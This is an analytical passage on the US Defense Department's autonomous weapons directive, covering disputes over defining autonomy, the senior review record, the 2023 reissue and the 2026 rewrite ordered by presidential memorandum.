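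They also propose new definitions, under which an autonomous weapon would be one "intended to select and engage targets" that no human has specifically decided to attack. Replacing the directive's "can select and engage targets" with this wording removes the overlap between the two 2012 definitions. But a weapon fully able to select and engage targets by itself would no longer count as autonomous if its owners meant to use it only against targets they had chosen.

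### Autonomy as an operational fact

Gubrud found the new definitions little different from the old. He replied that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the Terminator could count as semi-autonomous, so long as its orders came from a person and not from "an evil computer". A person who named one victim would have selected an individual target, and the machine's search for her would count as mere assistance. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but it is weaker against Scharre and Horowitz's underlying argument, which relies on homing weapons having little time and space in which to search. Their definition omits those limits, and adding them would exclude the Terminator.

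Under Gubrud's test, which he calls "autonomy without mystery", any weapon that completes an attack without further human intervention is autonomous, whatever its operator intended. If it does what the operator intended, that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". He also worries about weapons that need only a human "Go", which he considers nearly autonomous, because an operator who merely approves what the machine proposes has little real control. He accepts that his test covers many missiles already in service, and answers the point about the Wren by saying that "the fuss is not about the past, it is about the future".

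Gubrud also adopted a phrase from Heather Roff, a fellow critic, who had called the two categories a distinction without a difference. In *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (Duck of Minerva, 2015), Roff imagines a weapon that learns while deployed and recognises its targets from training data. Because someone chose that data and the directive does not define "operator", a military could say that the programmer had selected the targets. In the extreme, she argues, a military could make a weapon count as semi-autonomous just by calling it that. The directive is not quite that loose, since a set of training images does not identify an individual target or a specific group. The boundary between the categories is blurred, but it still separates clear cases such as the Wren and the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System.

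Roff's article is better evidence that experts couldn't apply the categories consistently. She writes that people still considered the Harpy semi-autonomous because a human had chosen hostile radars as its target in advance. A month later, Scharre and Horowitz called the same weapon fully autonomous. In 2016, Horowitz conceded that a "vast and murky gulf" lies between a simple bomb and a drone that decides whom to kill. He also saw no significant ethical difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous munitions, because a person chooses to launch either. Roff's wording is similar, but Horowitz drew the opposite lesson, that autonomous munitions are less worrying than people think.

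Roff later compiled a database of 284 deployed weapon systems from the five largest arms-exporting countries. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that most "smart" weapons scored high on moving by themselves and identifying targets, but few if any could set goals or make plans. Roff saw a push towards better target identification and towards weapons that take on "more things and vaguer tasks". This trend supports Gubrud's forecast of where development was heading, since a vaguer task leaves more of the target selection to the machine.

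### What each definition costs

Gubrud was willing to allow some of the weapons that his definition covers. One option was to exempt existing weapons, on the principle of "No guns allowed, except for antiques". He preferred a treaty that would list the permitted classes and set limits for each. It could leave out landmines and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates, since other treaties had dealt with them. It could permit automatic defences against incoming munitions if they had human supervision, a limited range and no ability to return fire by themselves. He wanted to ban "hunter-killer" weapons outright, or to limit them strictly if governments insisted on keeping some. He included both the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System in this class.

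| Weapon | Scharre and Horowitz's test | Gubrud's test | Gubrud's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren homing torpedo | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Unclear |
| Long Range Anti-Ship Missile | Semi-autonomous if a human chose the ship or group | Autonomous | Ban, or strict limits |
| Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System | Autonomous | Autonomous | Ban, or strict limits |
| Phalanx gun | Human-supervised autonomous | Autonomous | Permit, with limits |
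| Drone that waits for a "Go" | Semi-autonomous | Nearly autonomous | Permit, if an accountable operator makes each targeting decision |

Engineers can apply Gubrud's test by looking at what a weapon does. Under Scharre and Horowitz's test, two identical missiles can belong to different categories because their crews had different orders, and a foreign inspector would have no way of knowing. But Gubrud's test puts the Wren in the same category as the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, so only the list of exceptions would separate tolerable weapons from dangerous ones. He does not say how he would classify an ordinary homing missile such as the AMRAAM. To permit it while banning the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, negotiators would need a rule about how far a missile may search or how specific its target must be. Gubrud himself says that no autonomous system should seek "generic target classes",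 a rule very close to the line Scharre and Horowitz draw between homing and loitering weapons.

Gubrud wanted a human to make every decision in the use of nearly autonomous weapons, including the decision that a sensor image shows the chosen target. Inspectors could check this afterwards from an encrypted record of each decision and its data. The rule would be hard to meet for a missile designed to work out of radio contact, and navies that expect an enemy to jam their links would resist it.

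A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 includes a weaker form of the record. The bill would require autonomous systems to keep records of their "target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Investigators could use such a record to learn why a missile selected one ship over another, but keeping it would not require a human to have made the choice.

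### The line in 2026

The 2023 version of the directive keeps the two categories but defines "specific target group", which the 2012 glossary did not, as a discrete group of potential targets. Its examples, which Tan quotes, include "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". This example closely fits the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. An operator who designates a flotilla has selected a target group, and the missile may then choose a ship within it and still count as semi-autonomous. The definition therefore answers one of Gubrud's questions from 2015 in the permissive way he had feared. But the word "particular" weakens his criticism, because it suggests that an order to attack any armoured vehicle would be too broad.

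Tan, writing in Just Security in July 2026, gives an example of where the wording still fails. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The definition does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones attack unlawfully. A missile that reaches a dispersed flotilla poses the same problem. Tan wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a group must be in the update the White House has ordered.

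Tan also gives a current example of the nearly autonomous weapon Gubrud described. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still approve or abort each attack. Tan concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but that its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one. A human therefore stays in control only as long as the users choose to operate it that way.

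CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, also from July 2026, would widen the definition in another direction. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should include any software "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human intervention, even if it only commands other weapons. This would extend the directive to the programs that combine sensor data and assign targets, which a definition centred on missiles and drones can miss. Like Gubrud, they emphasise what a system can do, but they want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner because they fear it will fall behind Russia.

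It would not settle the dispute over selection. Software might propose a flotilla as a target, an officer might approve it after a glance at a screen, and a missile might then pick the ship. That approval could keep both the software and the missile classified as semi-autonomous, because the directive still doesn't specify how much thought a selection requires.

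## Whether the directive worked as a licence or a brake

Supporters of the policy now agree with Gubrud about what the directive allows. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote for CSIS in 2022 that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Horowitz makes the same points in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) and adds that the directive intentionally omits the words "in the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", because the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the kind of fighting.

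Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, gives an example of how flexible the standard is. The Air Force is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside piloted ones, and for now a human pilot would oversee their use of force. Horowitz imagines a commander sending a later model into a war zone with orders to attack enemy bombers, which it finds and fires at by itself. In his view the commander has supplied the human judgment by authorising the mission, provided testing has shown that the aircraft can recognise its targets accurately. This is very close to the reading Gubrud suspected in 2013.

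The directive's effect remains in dispute. Its supporters say that senior review adds scrutiny no other weapon faces, and that many people in the Pentagon mistook the directive for a prohibition, which slowed development. Allen and Horowitz disagree about how heavy the scrutiny is. If Horowitz is right that it amounts to "a simple checklist", most of the slowdown must have come from the misunderstanding rather than the review itself.

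### The belief in a ban

Statements by two officers are good evidence that the misunderstanding was real. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who ran capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Allen commented that Pelini "is simply wrong". The error is more striking given Pelini's job, because the directive expressly exempts from senior review some of the defensive weapons his office might have wanted. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said he thought current policy required a human in any decision to use lethal force against a person.

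Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports that some Pentagon leaders saw the review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade". Horowitz says that many insiders believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, and in 2025 he thought such myths were still holding the department back. They lasted at least until June 2026, when a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule, though the official may only have meant to reassure the public.

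It is much harder to tell what effect the belief had. Allen, Kahn and Horowitz do not name a weapon that anyone dropped or delayed because of it. Horowitz also had some interest in reporting confusion about the 2012 text, since it was one of his reasons for rewriting the directive. Still, Pelini's remark counts against Gubrud's claim that the directive would signal to developers that the Pentagon was serious about autonomous weapons. More than eight years after Carter signed it, Pelini, an officer who set requirements for new weapons, had taken the opposite message from it.

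This kind of brake isn't very secure because it depends on officials not knowing what the policy permits. It weakens whenever someone explains the text to them, as Allen, Kahn and Horowitz were all trying to do.

Immature technology might also explain the slow progress. Horowitz writes that by the time the Pentagon rewrote the directive, advances in AI had made possible some of what was science fiction in 2012. In July 2026 Bondar and Mande wrote for CSIS that no country had yet fielded a drone able to plan its route, find its target and choose how to strike it without help, though Russia had come closest. If countries with no such directive haven't managed it either, the directive may not be what slowed the United States.

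But that standard is more demanding than the directive's. Israel's Harpy has met the directive's definition for decades, so the United States could probably have fielded simple autonomous weapons after 2012 if it had wanted them badly enough. Technology therefore explains only part of the delay.

### The record of senior reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* cites the statement and offers two explanations. Either no proposed weapon had combined the autonomy and lethality that trigger a review, or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for any that did.

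The first explanation fits both sides of the argument. An Army office might want a drone that chooses its own targets, learn that three senior officials would have to approve it, and add a human operator to the design. The directive would then have worked as a brake, and the number of reviews would stay at zero. Another office might build a missile that searches for a ship on its own, and the Pentagon might classify it as semi-autonomous, as it did with the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. That would also leave the number of reviews at zero, but through what Gubrud would call a loophole.

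Allen thinks that "perhaps the strongest proof" of the review's rigour is that "no DOD organization has even tried" to pass it. But the lack of applicants proves rigour only if some offices wanted to build such a weapon and the review deterred them. There would also be no applicants if no office wanted one, or if the exempt categories already covered what offices wanted.

The timing of the review may also have kept the number at zero. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not regulate the research, prototypes and experiments that come before formal development. In early 2023, according to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced projects were still at that stage, including the Air Force's uncrewed jets and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord ships. Engineers can therefore work on an autonomous weapon for years before the three officials have to decide whether to approve it. By then the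 Pentagon may have spent so much on it that refusing would be awkward.

To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know which weapons the Pentagon has classified as semi-autonomous and why, and which proposals their sponsors changed or abandoned to avoid a review. The Pentagon has become less open since 2019. In January 2023 it told groups in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that it could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that the Pentagon gave the same answer to repeated questions up to October 2023. A spokesperson gave no reason.

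One official had said a little more at a conference that August, telling DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," and adding that the details were classified. This could mean that a weapon had entered senior review, or only that the department had begun to apply its new procedures. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that in November a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal assessment. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

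A weapon coming up for review would explain the change from "none" to "no comment", but so would a general rule of secrecy. The 2019 answer is weak evidence about the years since.

Some members of Congress may know more, because a law for the 2025 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also requires the Pentagon to notify those committees within 30 days of any waiver, describing the weapon, the reason and how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. This makes it harder to use a waiver to avoid the review quietly, although Congress finds out only after the Deputy Secretary has granted it.

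### What the 2023 reissue changed

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the new version of the directive in January 2023. Horowitz told reporters at the time that it made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". It changed several details but kept the definitions of the two main categories, the standard of appropriate human judgment and the two rounds of senior review.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
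|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 pages | 24 pages, including a flowchart of the approval process |
| Who approves before development | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics | Vice chairman; under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering |
| Who approves before fielding | The same three | Vice chairman; under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment |
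| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending manned bases and platforms | Also those defending deployed unmanned vehicles, and networked defences located away from what they protect |
| Commander's limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Grounds for a waiver | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |

The new version also created a permanent working group to advise the senior officials and answer questions from weapons developers. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the new version was "putting in place the mechanics". The old directive required a review, he said, but "didn't explain how to do the process", so a developer might not know whom to approach or how to begin. One of the three required signatures belonged to an under secretary whose post had ceased to exist in 2018.

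Gubrud argued that the 2012 directive gave developers a set procedure for getting autonomous weapons approved. Scharre says it set out the criteria for approval but omitted much of the procedure. The directive therefore worked less well as a licence than Gubrud thought, and the 2023 version came closer to what he had described.

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association drew a similar conclusion from the added rules. He said they might look daunting, but he thought they were meant to give "a green light to commanders and project managers", who could now see what they had to do. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and did nothing to curb proliferation. Ten years earlier, her organisation had called the directive the world's first moratorium. Klare and Wareham disliked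 much the same change that Scharre welcomed, because their main concern was arms control, whereas he wanted a review process that worked.

The new exemptions loosen the policy more directly. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to defend itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without having gone through senior review, so long as it did not target people. He pointed out that tanks usually have people inside, and that almost any shot a drone fires in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. The exemption does require an operator to supervise the weapon, which makes the example less alarming, but the operator may be far away. Breaking Defense notes that if a networked defence loses its connection, it may still fire with nobody on site to stop it.

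Other changes tighten the policy. The Pentagon must apply its 2020 ethical principles for AI, which include requirements that systems be traceable and governable. Kahn notes that a weapon already in service now explicitly needs senior review if a modification gives it enough autonomy. This closes a gap that would have mattered more as software updates replaced new hardware.

Allen, by contrast, had worried that the review could be too burdensome for weapons that use machine learning. These may need frequent retraining on new data, and he feared that a new senior review each time would make the process "an insurmountable one". He suggested that the officials should approve the method of retraining and list in advance the new features that would require another review. For a weapon that changes every few weeks, the strength of the review depends a good deal on how the Pentagon handles retraining.

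### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires military AI to be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested. It does not mention senior review, which officials could plausibly treat as either an unnecessary barrier or part of the required testing.

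The deadline for the update was 3 September. Searches on 6 December 2026 found no report that the Pentagon had issued it, so it is not yet publicly known whether the update keeps, weakens or drops the senior review. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

Other decisions that year pointed towards faster deployment. The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to CSIS. It also plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027, though Congress must first authorise it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive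 actions" against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, saw the existing directive as a brake and feared that a hurried rewrite would remove its protections. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host US forces. He warned that those countries might then close their bases or airspace to the United States, and that an adversary who understood this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

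Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, since troops have good reason not to want ones that fail. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider that March, he had argued that the directive isn't what keeps humans involved in battlefield decisions. It governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while the law of war and separate Pentagon rules govern the use of force. Schneider asked how much anyone could rely on those rules if the Pentagon's leaders disregarded them. Horowitz replied that this would be a problem with the Pentagon's obedience to the law, not with autonomous weapons in particular.

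A commander's legal duties offer some protection, but they apply when a weapon is already in the field. The senior review seems useful because it is supposed to catch an unreliable weapon earlier and requires named officials to take responsibility for it. But the review is easy to remove, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without a vote in Congress.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year would write the existing review process into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon record failures and near misses in a central repository. An independent testing office would check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch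 a nuclear weapon.

Yet the committee did not set out to discourage autonomous weapons, and its text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It took most of these provisions from a Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, whose stated purposes include a policy on "maximizing autonomy". If the committee's text became law, the Pentagon would be instructed by statute to pursue autonomous weapons and required to review some of them first. Neither provision would settle how much human judgment is "appropriate", a word the bill keeps but, as NOTUS observes, does not define.

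The House committee's shorter version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves more of the detail to the department. The Senate bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final act.
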